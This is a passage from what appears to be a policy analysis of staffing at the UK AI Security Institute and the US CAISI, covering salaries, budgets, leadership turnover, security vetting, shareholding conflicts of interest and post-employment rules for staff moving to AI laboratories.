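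The same arithmetic implies about 180 employees and total spending of some $455,000 per employee, close to AISI's budget of about $440,000 per employee. The agreement is reassuring, although the think tank used AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks. The computing budget, under $6 million a year, looks low for an organisation that would test every important model repeatedly. If computing cost more, the share for staff would fall.

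The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo with figures from mid-2025, gives a wider range of $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set the centre up. It proposes 80 to 150 technical staff. At the Institute for Progress's $350,000 each, they would cost $28 million to $53 million, or about two-fifths of the lower budget and one-third of the higher one, before counting policy and support staff. The share for staff is probably smaller than in the other estimate because the memo also includes a computing facility secure enough to keep hostile states from stealing the models under test. An inspectorate that held companies' models on its own machines would need something similar, and its buildings and computers might cost more than its inspectors.

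Neither estimate is based on CAISI matching the laboratories' pay. Doing so would be expensive but not absurd. Raising 100 technical staff from $195,200 to $440,000, the middle of OpenAI's agent safety range, would cost about $24 million a year before payroll costs. That would take the Institute for Progress's estimate for CAISI from $84 million to about $108 million. AISI has a yearly budget of £66 million. Raising 100 of its staff to Anthropic's London minimum of £260,000 would cost at least £11.5 million a year, or about £15 million if their average salary is around the middle of the present scale.

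Matching the shares at OpenAI's 2025 average would cost $150 million a year for 100 people, almost twice the cost of the whole centre. Without the shares, a CAISI researcher on $440,000 would still get less than a quarter of the OpenAI researcher's total pay. A government could therefore pay a good deal more and remain far behind. It would have to decide whether the extra money would bring in people who now refuse, or would mostly go to people who would have come anyway.

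### Whether the gap makes recruitment impossible

AISI has more than 100 technical staff on the salaries above, and its leaders include people who held senior jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mahmood's heading "The Federal Government Cannot Attract High-Quality AI Talent" is therefore wrong if applied to governments in general.

One reason is that many good researchers do not have a £260,000 offer. Anthropic tells applicants for its London alignment job that it is giving priority to its San Francisco teams and may not reply unless the applicant is an unusually strong fit. For much of its hiring, AISI is probably competing with universities, non-profit groups and ordinary technology companies, and £105,000 is a very good salary compared with university pay. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that places technologists in agencies for one or two years, provides some American evidence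 too. It received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Mahmood. However, expressing interest involves no commitment, and probably few of the 35,000 have worked at a frontier laboratory.

An inspectorate on AISI's salaries could probably fill most of its technical jobs and still struggle to find inspectors who had trained a frontier model themselves. The pay gap is largest for people with several years at a successful laboratory, who have the highest salaries and probably the largest grants of shares. An institute also needs these people as its technical core. AISI has recruited some of them but has not said how many, so its total of 100 does not show that it has solved this part of the problem. The Institute for Progress's plan makes a similar distinction. It budgets for ordinary technical staff at the top of the federal scale and proposes special rates only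 for senior ones.

### Whether mission makes pay unimportant

People accept large pay cuts to work at AISI, partly for the work itself and the chance to influence governments. This does not necessarily mean that an institute can rely on these motives to save money on pay.

AISI evidently does not think its mission is enough to attract researchers without extra pay. At the rates in its table, allowances for 100 technical staff cost between £2.5 million and £7 million a year. Without an allowance, a Level 7 researcher would be offered £74,605. Nobody has tried recruiting at that salary, so it is unknown how many would still come, but the government took these jobs out of its digital pay framework, which suggests that it expected too few good candidates at the normal rate.

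The laboratories also offer a mission. Anthropic asks applicants for its alignment job to care about the effects of AI, and describes its purpose as making AI safe and beneficial. OpenAI's agent safety team says it aims to reduce the chance of severe accidents. Someone who wants to make AI safer can do so at either company for about twice AISI's top salary, plus shares. AISI has to persuade them that the work is more valuable when a government does it, which is harder than persuading someone to choose public service over a job in advertising technology.

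Mahmood's own account is consistent with this. Mahmood reports that many top AI researchers choose an employer for its mission and its resemblance to a start-up, and lists low pay as a separate obstacle to federal hiring. A strong mission makes people willing to accept a larger pay cut, and a reasonable salary means more people can afford to act on the mission, particularly those with a family to house in London or Washington.

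Comparing the two institutes also suggests that salary is only part of the explanation. CAISI's top salary is slightly higher than AISI's, yet CAISI appears to be much smaller. Much of that difference comes from its budget, which limits how many people it can hire.

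## Attracting and keeping people from the laboratories

AISI has persuaded well-known researchers to leave OpenAI and Google DeepMind for much lower pay by appealing to its mission. In a 2023 report quoted by Computer Weekly, the taskforce that became AISI said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, and added: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Several of the most senior recruits have since left or gone part-time.

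The table lists six senior people who came to the institutes from industry or universities, followed by four directors who came from government.

| Person | Came from | Role | Dates | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, earlier OpenAI | AISI research director, then chief scientist | April 2024–2026 | Founding a non-profit for alignment research |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | AISI chief technology officer | 2023–September 2026 | Vice-chair of AISI; part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
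| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford and Google DeepMind | AISI research director | From January 2024 | Still there in mid-2026 |
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | AISI research director | From 2023; left by late 2026 | University of Oxford |
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investing | AISI chair | From June 2023 | Still there in mid-2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, earlier OpenAI | Head of AI safety, then senior adviser, at CAISI | From 2024 | Joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, while still an adviser |
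| Oliver Ilott | Prime Minister's private office | AISI director | 2023–August 2025 | Senior AI posts in government |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | AISI interim director | Autumn 2025–August 2026 | GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Adviser at DSIT | AISI director | From August 2026 | In post |
| Elizabeth Kelly | US government | CAISI director | February 2024–February 2025 | Not reported when she left |

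Fewer of these people came from frontier laboratories than the first six rows might suggest. Irving moved from Google DeepMind and Leung from OpenAI, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). Summerfield held his laboratory job alongside a professorship, according to the University of Oxford's profile, *Christopher Summerfield*. Gal was an Oxford academic when the taskforce made him its first research director, according to Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*. Hogarth was an investor, and Christiano had left OpenAI about three years before joining the American institute.

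At this level, the only evidence that a government can hire someone straight from a full-time laboratory job is two such hires. AISI has hired others at lower levels. When it advertised for a *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)*, it described a unit of about 120 researchers, engineers and programme managers from laboratories, universities and government, but did not say how many came from each.

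CAISI has lost much of Christiano's help without his resigning. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his original job as designing and running tests of frontier models, especially for capabilities that affect national security. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government work in the past tense, but the foundation called him a current senior adviser at CAISI and said he would recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The foundation is probably right, because it would have little reason to announce recusals for a job he had left. CAISI can still ask for his advice, but not on the testing it hired him to do.

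### Joint leadership by an official and a scientist

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for two "equal co-leaders", a Director and a Chief Research Officer. The Director leads on policy, national security and operations, and the Chief Research Officer on scientific direction, technical capability and research impact. According to AISI, they share responsibility for the institute's strategy, delivery and reputation.

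Few people could do the jobs of both Director and Chief Research Officer at the AI Security Institute (AISI). The *Chief Research Officer* advertisement required a significant body of original research in frontier AI, enough credibility to deal with the laboratories directly, and the ability to attract world-class researchers. Applicants for Director needed a record of running a complex, high-profile organisation, but could learn the technical side quickly if they did not already know it. AISI offered the Chief Research Officer £230,000 to £240,000, which was far more than it offered the Director and about 90% of the lowest salary Anthropic advertises for alignment research in London.

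The arrangement lets a scientist lead an institute without managing its budget, vetting and relations with ministers, work that probably wouldn't attract anyone from a laboratory. Its weakness is that two equal leaders may disagree, and AISI did not say in either advertisement who would then decide.

So far only the Director's half seems to be in place. De Zoete took that job in August 2026 and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. De Zoete's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, says he led the work to set up AISI while he was the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2023–24, and had earlier co-founded a company that switched people's energy suppliers. Burnikell's biography, *Nate Burnikell*, describes a career civil servant who joined the taskforce in 2023 and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams. When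 the two wrote to the Prime Minister at the end of November, AISI called them its "Directors". It does not appear to have announced a Chief Research Officer by then, almost six months after advertising the job. An appointment may be coming, but the scientific post looks harder to fill, even at a much higher salary.

No AISI director has yet served three years. The first, Ilott, had run the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, with AISI among his responsibilities, and a year later he moved to lead a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont had replaced him at AISI. Beaumont went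 back to GCHQ within a year. These moves were less disruptive than they look, because Ilott was promoted to a job overseeing the institute he had built, and both of the people who took over in 2026 had been involved in its early days in 2023.

CAISI's leadership has been much less stable. Kelly left after a year, according to Insurance Journal. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* reported that two later directors also left, Collin Burns after four days and Chris Fall after three months.

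### Why Irving joined

Irving's reasons for joining and leaving AISI are unusually easy to trace because he has written about both. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he gave two main reasons.

He thought that AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. Every existing approach had important problems to solve before anyone could rely on it, many of which researchers had known about for years. In his view, most people at the laboratories meant well but were under constant market pressure to put speed ahead of caution. Provided that someone explained the risks and uncertainties to governments, they could help companies coordinate on safer choices.

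Irving also expected to make more difference at AISI than on a laboratory's safety team. Safety research was short of people everywhere, but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, particularly of senior researchers. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. The shortage should become a weaker reason to join as an institute grows, since each additional researcher adds less. It still applies to people as senior as Irving, because AISI has so few of them.

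Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety research inside a laboratory makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He believed the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but he found the question uncomfortable to live with every day and said it was a relief to do work he was sure was good overall. Laboratories cannot provide that relief by raising salaries, but the relief only appeals to people who already had the worry.

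He quickly gained the influence he had hoped for. In his first few days he was helping to word the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and he then went to the summit with the British delegation. He also had a lot of say over his own work. When he asked, before joining, what he would do if other people were already running the evaluations, someone replied, "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with ideas. He went on to work on safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. By the end he was spending about 80% of his time advising most of the institute's research teams.

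He was enthusiastic about his colleagues, who included diplomats, lawyers and policy officials as well as machine-learning researchers.

### Access to models and freedom to do research

AISI also promises recruits access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish. This is a very good offer for a university researcher, but someone already at a laboratory has to give something up to accept it. An Anthropic researcher can study Anthropic's models in depth but normally sees little of its competitors' unreleased work. At AISI, the same researcher would see models from several companies but would not learn how the companies train them. Opportunities to publish are also limited, since AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times.

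Irving used to think that depth of access mattered most. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed he was largely giving up safety research to advise on policy, because the research he cared about seemed to need a laboratory's models and scale. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to leave AISI, he called this "a bad take". Some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the newest models, and people who do it can easily come to see it as the important part. Irving thinks that this, along with cultural preferences and some groupthink, has kept the companies' safety teams to a fairly narrow set of strategies. He doubts that these will be enough, and independent researchers can try others.

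Irving concluded that some of AISI's work is good because a government does it, and some because AISI is an independent group of talented researchers. This may help recruitment, since other people in laboratories probably underrate independent research as he did. It may also make them harder to keep, because a non-profit can offer independent research without the civil service rules, and Irving is leaving to start one. He is leaving for family reasons and to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he called AISI his favourite job so far, so working in government does not seem to be the reason. But a researcher who thought that good safety work could happen only in a laboratory or a government would have fewer places to go.

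Irving also found that the friction of working in government had in many ways decreased. His explanation was that officials tend to give a team more freedom when it has used its existing freedom to get results. The Civil Service Commission's behaviour fits this, as it allowed AISI more exceptions once AISI had strengthened its procedures. But a new inspectorate would have no results to show when it most needed the freedom, so it might have to negotiate its exemptions before it opened.

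Both essays are partly recruitment material. AISI published the first, both encourage readers to apply, and Irving will keep advising the institute. People who turned AISI down, or who left annoyed, have less reason to write about it. Irving's account of his mistake is more persuasive than his praise for his colleagues, because he had nothing obvious to gain from admitting the mistake.

Others have given shorter but similar accounts. Hogarth told The New York Times that joining was an "expensive" choice, and not a trivial one for somebody with a mortgage, but that he believed government had a role to play. The newspaper also reported that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages.

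### Whether senior researchers bring in others

AISI tried early on to hire a few respected researchers who would attract more. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, Hogarth (2024) announced Irving and Summerfield as research directors and reported that the institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. According to the trade body techUK (2024), the report stressed "talent density", the idea that good researchers want to work alongside other good researchers.

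Hiring a respected senior researcher probably helps an institute recruit others. A candidate in early 2024 could not easily tell whether a new government team was any good, but could see that a former team leader at OpenAI and DeepMind had been willing to join it. The taskforce had also found that, besides money, researchers valued the prestige of the top laboratories and the chance to learn there. A senior researcher can bring some of that prestige and some of those chances to learn to an institute.

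AISI's growth is consistent with the theory. DSIT had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, when Hogarth arrived in June 2023 (AI Security Institute, 2024). The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 by mid-2026. But the first 23 joined before Irving started work, so if senior colleagues attracted them, it was mainly Gal, Leung and Hogarth. AISI also got permission to hire faster in 2024 and could pay its technical allowances, and either of these might explain most of the growth.

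There is little evidence from outside the institute. The best example may be Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team. The profile *Xander Davies*, from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a doctoral student at Oxford under Gal. Gal, a research director, may have recruited Davies through his personal network, but Davies could equally have met Gal at AISI and begun the doctorate afterwards.

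CAISI's experience suggests that a famous researcher helps an institute to recruit only if it has money to hire people. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Few researchers would have been more likely to attract others to a new institute, but CAISI's small budget left it little money to hire anyone who might have followed him. Where there are jobs to offer, senior researchers probably do help, mainly by making the institute credible. AISI could find out more by asking its new staff why they applied.

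### How long people are expected to stay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for the shortest commitments from some of the people it finds hardest to recruit. It wanted a cyber security researcher who could work at least four days a week and stay for at least 24 months, according to its *Cyber Security researcher* advertisement. It asked for only 12 months from a research director, according to a summary of that advertisement on the careers site PitchMeAI. It expects the new Chief Research Officer to stay for one year and the Director for three.

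Short appointments make sense as a way to recruit, because a leading scientist may be willing to leave a laboratory for a year but not for three, and may decide to stay longer after arriving. The risk is that the shortest stays occur in the jobs where a departure disrupts the most people. A research director who leaves after 12 months may barely have finished building a team.

The expectations are also weak. AISI told applicants for both leadership jobs that the expected stay would not be in their contract or bind either side. It asks researchers to stay for 24 months, which is also the length of all its listed appointments by exception, so the commitment and the appointment end at the same time. The Civil Service Commission grants most extensions, but this is still a bad time to leave researchers unsure of their future, especially if a laboratory is offering them a job.

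Some staff never planned to stay long. A few told The New York Times that they saw their time at AISI as a government "tour of duty". An institute that plans for short stays can work well with such people, and may recruit some who would refuse a permanent job.

Others might stay longer if they could advance. Peter Wallich, the former AISI adviser, told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures in the British public sector can lead to frustration. He gave no examples, and as an adviser he may have been thinking more of the ordinary civil service grades than of AISI's technical levels. But the technical levels could cause a similar problem, because none has a salary range wider than £10,000. A researcher at the top of one level can get a substantial rise only by moving up to the next, whereas a laboratory can give a valued engineer more money or shares without changing their job.

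### Where leavers go

None of the AISI research leaders in the table left to take a job at a frontier laboratory. Irving is starting a non-profit, and Gal is at Oxford. Leung had divided her time between two full-time roles, as chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser, since August 2025. She gave up both because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office. Wallich went to the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit that works on AI safety. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Rajkumar left in August 2024 after two years in the civil service.

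This record is better than one might expect given the pay gap, but it covers only a handful of prominent people, most of whom cared about AI safety long before they joined. A cyber security engineer who leaves AISI for OpenAI after two years does not make the news, so engineers could be returning to the laboratories in large numbers without outsiders knowing.

AISI has been good at keeping in touch with people who leave. Irving remains an adviser and Leung is vice-chair, which helps with strategy and with recruiting their successors. But a part-time adviser cannot lead a team or spend a week trying to break a model's safeguards. An inspectorate would also find it harder to keep such ties with former staff who went to work for companies it inspected.

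Geography probably also contributes to turnover. AISI recruits from around the world, and people who move abroad for a job often go home for reasons their employer can do little about, as Irving did when he returned to California. Most of an inspectorate's staff would live abroad, wherever it had its headquarters. It could reduce the problem by opening an office in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many potential recruits already live, although some member states might object to having so many inspectors in one country.

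### What turnover would cost

There appears to be no published turnover figure for AISI, either in parliamentary answers or in freedom-of-information releases. The nearest is a June 2024 response from DSIT about its funding and workforce, which covered the whole department and withheld some of the information. CAISI's turnover is no better documented.

If an institute's headcount is steady, the number of people it must replace each year equals its headcount divided by the average stay in years. AISI's research unit, with about 120 people, would need 60 replacements a year if staff stayed for two years on average, and 30 if they stayed for four.

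Judging by the careers in the table, two or three years is a reasonable guess for how long senior people stay. Irving stayed for a little over two years and Leung for nearly three. But counting only people who have left makes stays seem too short, because it omits those still there, such as Summerfield and Hogarth. Junior engineers may also behave differently from leaders, because they have less money saved and more to gain from a laboratory salary.

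In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had eight entries on its jobs page, at least four of which were invitations to express interest rather than specific vacancies. This suggests that AISI is not replacing 50 people a year, but it does not settle the question, because AISI can hire several people from one advertisement.

AISI has grown so fast that its past departures would be a poor guide to future ones, even if it published the figures. If every researcher stayed for exactly two years, the 30 or so who were there in May 2024 would all have left by May 2026, an average of 15 a year. The 100 who were there in mid-2026 would all leave by mid-2028, an average of 50 a year. Departures would more than triple even if staff were just as happy at work. A new inspectorate should expect the same delay between hiring and departures, and should not conclude from few departures in its first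 two years that it has no problem keeping people.

Each departure also takes up the time of the remaining staff. If AISI put three candidates through its two to four interviews for every job, 50 replacements would mean 300 to 600 interviews a year, many of them needing a technical interviewer. If new staff then take six months to become fully productive, someone who stays for two years is fully productive for 75% of their time, and someone who stays for four years for about 88%. Across 100 staff, the longer stay adds the equivalent of 12 or 13 people. At AISI's total spending of about £330,000 per employee, that is worth roughly £4 million a year, or £40,000 for each of the 100. Spending up to that much per person on better pay or faster promotion would be worthwhile if it doubled the average stay. Nobody knows whether it would, and it would have done little to keep someone who was moving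 to California for family reasons.

Staff with laboratory experience are the hardest to replace. If 20 of an institute's 100 technical staff came from frontier laboratories and stayed for two years each, it would have to recruit ten replacements a year from a few companies that were trying to keep their staff. If they stayed for four years, it would need five a year. An inspectorate that could not expect to recruit ten such people a year would do better to hire fewer and work harder to keep them, or to train more of its own staff in the skills it wanted from the laboratories.

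## Nationality, security vetting and financial ties

A researcher who accepts the pay and likes the work may still not qualify for a job at an institute, or may be hired but excluded from some of its most important meetings. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, while CAISI hires only American citizens. Both institutes also want to hire people who may own shares in the companies whose models they would test, and may later want to return to those companies.

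### Who may apply

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sponsors visas for its technical staff, according to its *Careers* page. Applicants for its other jobs have to meet the civil service nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship, EU settled status or indefinite leave to remain in Britain. AISI could therefore bring over an engineer from Brazil to test models, but usually not an American to run its operations.

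NIST makes no such distinction and requires US citizenship for every job at CAISI. CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, but a researcher who has lived in the city for ten years on a visa or a green card cannot join its staff.

AISI can recruit nearly everyone CAISI can, and many others. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, is American, but CAISI could not hire his British equivalent. How much this limits CAISI depends on how many laboratory researchers are foreign citizens. If half were, CAISI would have to persuade twice as large a proportion of the rest to hire the same number. A centre of 20 or 25 people can probably fill its jobs with Americans anyway. The citizenship restriction would matter more for the 180-person centre that the Institute for Progress's budget implies, or when CAISI wanted one of the few people in the world with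 a particular skill.

### What vetting rules out

One advantage of the citizenship rule is that CAISI can put all its staff forward for security clearance, which in the US is normally open only to citizens. AISI can hire a foreign expert and then find that they do not qualify for vetting. Britain has three main levels of vetting.

| Vetting level | What it is for | UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|---|
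| Counter Terrorism Check | Work close to public figures or at sensitive sites | At least 2 years |
| Security Clearance | Regular access to secret information | At least 2 years |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to top secret information | At least 10 years |

AISI's listed appointments by exception last two years, which is also the period of UK residence usually required for Security Clearance. Someone who moves to London to join AISI would therefore usually qualify at about the time their appointment ended. Practically no such recruit could obtain Developed Vetting, since a person who arrived when AISI opened in November 2023 would have to wait until late 2033. The two-year requirement is for recent residence, so it could also affect a British citizen returning from several years at a laboratory in California.

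Foreign researchers can do plenty of useful work at AISI without vetting, but some of its most sensitive work, on weapons and cyberattacks, draws on what the intelligence agencies know. Peter Wallich, the former AISI adviser, told GovInsider that clearance is slow and restrictive, and that it can keep specialists who have not lived in Britain for long from explaining what they know in classified meetings. A colleague with clearance can present the expert's results, but may not be able to answer follow-up questions. The expert also doesn't hear the agencies' response, which might have led to a better test.

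Wallich gave no waiting times. Any delay takes up a larger share of a short appointment. Six months spent waiting for clearance, for example, is a quarter of a 24-month appointment.

An international inspectorate could not use a citizenship rule like CAISI's, because it would have to hire from many countries. It would also start without its own vetting service, and its member states might not trust each other's vetting.

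### Shares in a former employer

Financial ties matter because a test result can affect a company's value. An evaluator who owns Anthropic shares gains if Anthropic's model does well and may also gain if OpenAI's does badly, so the conflict of interest extends to competitors' models.

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is an average of about $44 million each. A few enormous holdings probably pull the average far above what a typical employee has, but even one-hundredth of that average would be more than two years' pay at AISI's top salary.

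In the United States, the researcher CAISI sought for frontier assessment would have to file Form OGE-450, a confidential report on their financial interests, within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Ethics officials can check the report for conflicts of interest, but the public cannot see it. A researcher could learn a month into the job that they must sell their shares, so an institute would do better to discuss shareholdings before making an offer.

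### Standing aside

The mildest remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, or taking no part in decisions that affect a particular company. It suits people with broad duties. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, agreed not to take part in procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest. He continued to work at Plural, an investment firm, but stayed out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope.

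Recusal is much less useful for testers. A small team that tests every leading model has little use for someone who must avoid Anthropic's models and perhaps its competitors' too. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, for example, he withdrew from all model evaluations. US law allows an agency to waive a conflict if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the employee's integrity. That might help someone with a few thousand dollars of Google shares, but hardly someone with millions in Anthropic.

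Recusal also has to satisfy outsiders who cannot check whether it is being followed. Matt Clifford, who helped to create the taskforce that became AISI, took a job at Anthropic in September 2026 while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of research. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from its business with ARIA. He resigned as chair within days, after an MP raised the conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had alleged he did anything improper. In the Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, still asked ministers what checks they had made and whether they had considered how the arrangement would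 look. Holding both jobs at once is worse than owning some old shares, but an evaluator relying on recusal could expect similar questions.

### Selling the shares

Selling a financial stake removes the conflict more completely. Ian Hogarth, for example, agreed in June 2023 to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) or tools for making them safe, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

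DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* identifies four investments directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although DSIT did not consider it within scope. He sold at the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their value on the day of the sale, so he could not profit from any later rise in price and had no reason to delay selling. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. DSIT gives no reason for this exception, but it can be hard to find a buyer for shares in a private company.

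The process was slower and less open than this summary suggests. Munby (2023), then DSIT's most senior official, told a House of Lords committee in October 2023 that the department was still putting measures in place for each of his holdings. Munby also declined to publish the agreement, calling it commercially sensitive. DSIT later published the main terms, but for at least four months, while the taskforce prepared for the Bletchley summit, outsiders had to trust that the arrangements were adequate.

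Hogarth called his choice "expensive", and the rise in Anthropic's value supports that description. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that it had 13.4 billion shares trading at $88.30 in November 2026. That made it worth nearly $1.2 trillion, about 300 times as much. Early investors' stakes grew by less because Anthropic issued new shares. But even if this had cut Hogarth's percentage of the company by two-thirds, his stake would have grown about a hundredfold.

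As an investor, he at least owned his shares outright. Laboratory employees normally receive shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over several years, and they lose the unvested ones if they resign. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over AI safety concerns, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). No conflict-of-interest rule made him give it up, so an institute cannot remove this cost by relaxing its own rules. If a laboratory let a departing researcher's shares keep vesting while the researcher tested its models, the conflict of interest would be worse.

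Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public price, there are few buyers, and the company can often block a sale. A new official might have to wait for their old employer to arrange one, which would give that company some influence over the finances of someone evaluating it.

Anthropic's stock market listing only partly solves this, because employees and other insiders had agreed to a lock-up that restricts when they can sell. Up to 315 million shares belonging to current and former staff, consultants and non-founder directors became eligible for sale on the first day. Further batches follow from mid-December 2026, and the last only after about a year. A researcher who joined AISI this winter might therefore have to keep some shares for months, and avoid work affecting Anthropic in the meantime. Once the lock-up ends, the listing could help recruitment,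 because someone who has sold a few million dollars of shares can more easily accept £145,000 a year.

A sale also triggers tax on the gain. Section 1043 of the US tax code lets a federal employee postpone this tax when ethics rules require the sale. The employee must get a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics before selling, then put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. This helps someone with a large gain, but it doesn't make up for losing the shares' future growth, which was the main cost for Hogarth.

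Mahmood lists divestment among the reasons AI experts hesitate to join the US government, but does not estimate how many it puts off. Among other remedies, Mahmood proposes a reserve of part-time "special government employees", who would serve up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. This might work for advice on buying software, but it would be a poor choice for testing frontier models because the evaluator would still be on a laboratory's payroll.

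Giving up shares does not always resolve concerns about a recruit's ties to a laboratory. The White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director over his ties to Anthropic, although he had reportedly given up valuable shares to take the job.

### Going back to industry

British civil servants need permission for some jobs they take after leaving. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply for two years to senior civil servants and normally for one year to everyone else, including people on fixed-term contracts. Officials below the most senior grades have to apply for permission only in certain circumstances, such as when they have dealt with the new employer in the previous two years or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors.

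Almost anyone who has tested frontier models at AISI would meet at least one of these conditions if they moved to a laboratory. For someone on a 24-month appointment, the two-year period covers their whole time at the institute. Their department can then approve the job, impose a waiting period of up to two years, stop the person lobbying government, or keep them away from particular parts of the new employer's business. If it imposes a waiting period, it should try to find the person other work, and can consider paying them if there is none.

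The conditions can be light. DSIT let its head of AI engineering leave on 1 December 2025 and start as a member of technical staff at Anthropic the next day. He had to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve Anthropic until he left, and he could not use privileged information from his government work. A deputy director for international AI policy left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic's external affairs team 18 days later. DSIT told her not to engage with the government for three months and not to lobby it for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year, but allowed her to work on Anthropic's existing agreement with the government.

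DSIT does not list either official as AISI staff. They were two of the ten senior leavers whose cases it published for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. None of the four on the 2026 list went to a frontier laboratory (DSIT, 2026). But departments publish these summaries only for senior civil servants. Most of AISI's researchers are probably below that level, despite their high pay, so the published cases provide little evidence of where those researchers go.

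Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as Prime Minister, faced much stricter conditions when he became a part-time adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the advice of the committee that then oversaw such moves, barred him from lobbying the government or starting any contact with it on Anthropic's behalf, and limited him to advising on strategy, economics and geopolitics. These limits ran for two years from the day he left office. Because he had left 14 months before, they covered only about ten months of the new job. Sunak said he would give the pay to charity. How strict the conditions are seems to depend more on a person's political influence than on their technical knowledge. That makes sense for lobbying, but an engineer who knows how AISI looks for dangerous capabilities could be more useful to a laboratory trying to pass its tests.

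The United States offers a clearer example of a move to a tested company. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, oversaw the agreements that let the centre test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* now lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments. Her move shows that American rules allow it, but it is not evidence that she favoured Anthropic while in office, and the agreements also covered Anthropic's main competitor.

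### How strong the rules are

American law restricts what former officials can do for a new employer, not whether they can join it. The Federal Trade Commission, a competition and consumer protection agency, summarised the main restrictions in its *Rules of Practice* (2026). Former employees can never represent someone else before the government on a specific case they took a substantial part in. For two years after leaving, they also cannot do so on cases that were pending under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials also cannot lobby their old agency for one year.

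None of this covers help behind the scenes. A former CAISI tester could join a laboratory immediately and help it prepare for CAISI's next test, as long as a colleague dealt with CAISI. Other laws protect secrets such as a competitor's confidential data, but much of a tester's value lies in general knowledge of which methods work.

The British rules are broader than the American ones, since a department can delay a move altogether, but they are harder to enforce. Breaking the American restrictions can be a crime. Eric Pickles, a former chair of ACOBA, told MPs that the British body was "next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The Civil Service Commission took over its work on senior officials in October 2025, but in July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission was still urging the government to explore sanctions for breaches (Civil Service World, 2026, *Cabinet Office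 “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*).

Enforcement may improve for the grades that matter most to AISI. The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2026) announced the first audits of how departments handle applications below director-general level, and a review of the rules, due to finish in autumn 2026. Gisela Stuart, the Commission's head, said the review would look at how the rules could support a civil service in which moving in and out was "possible and positive".

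### Whether to ban moves to the laboratories

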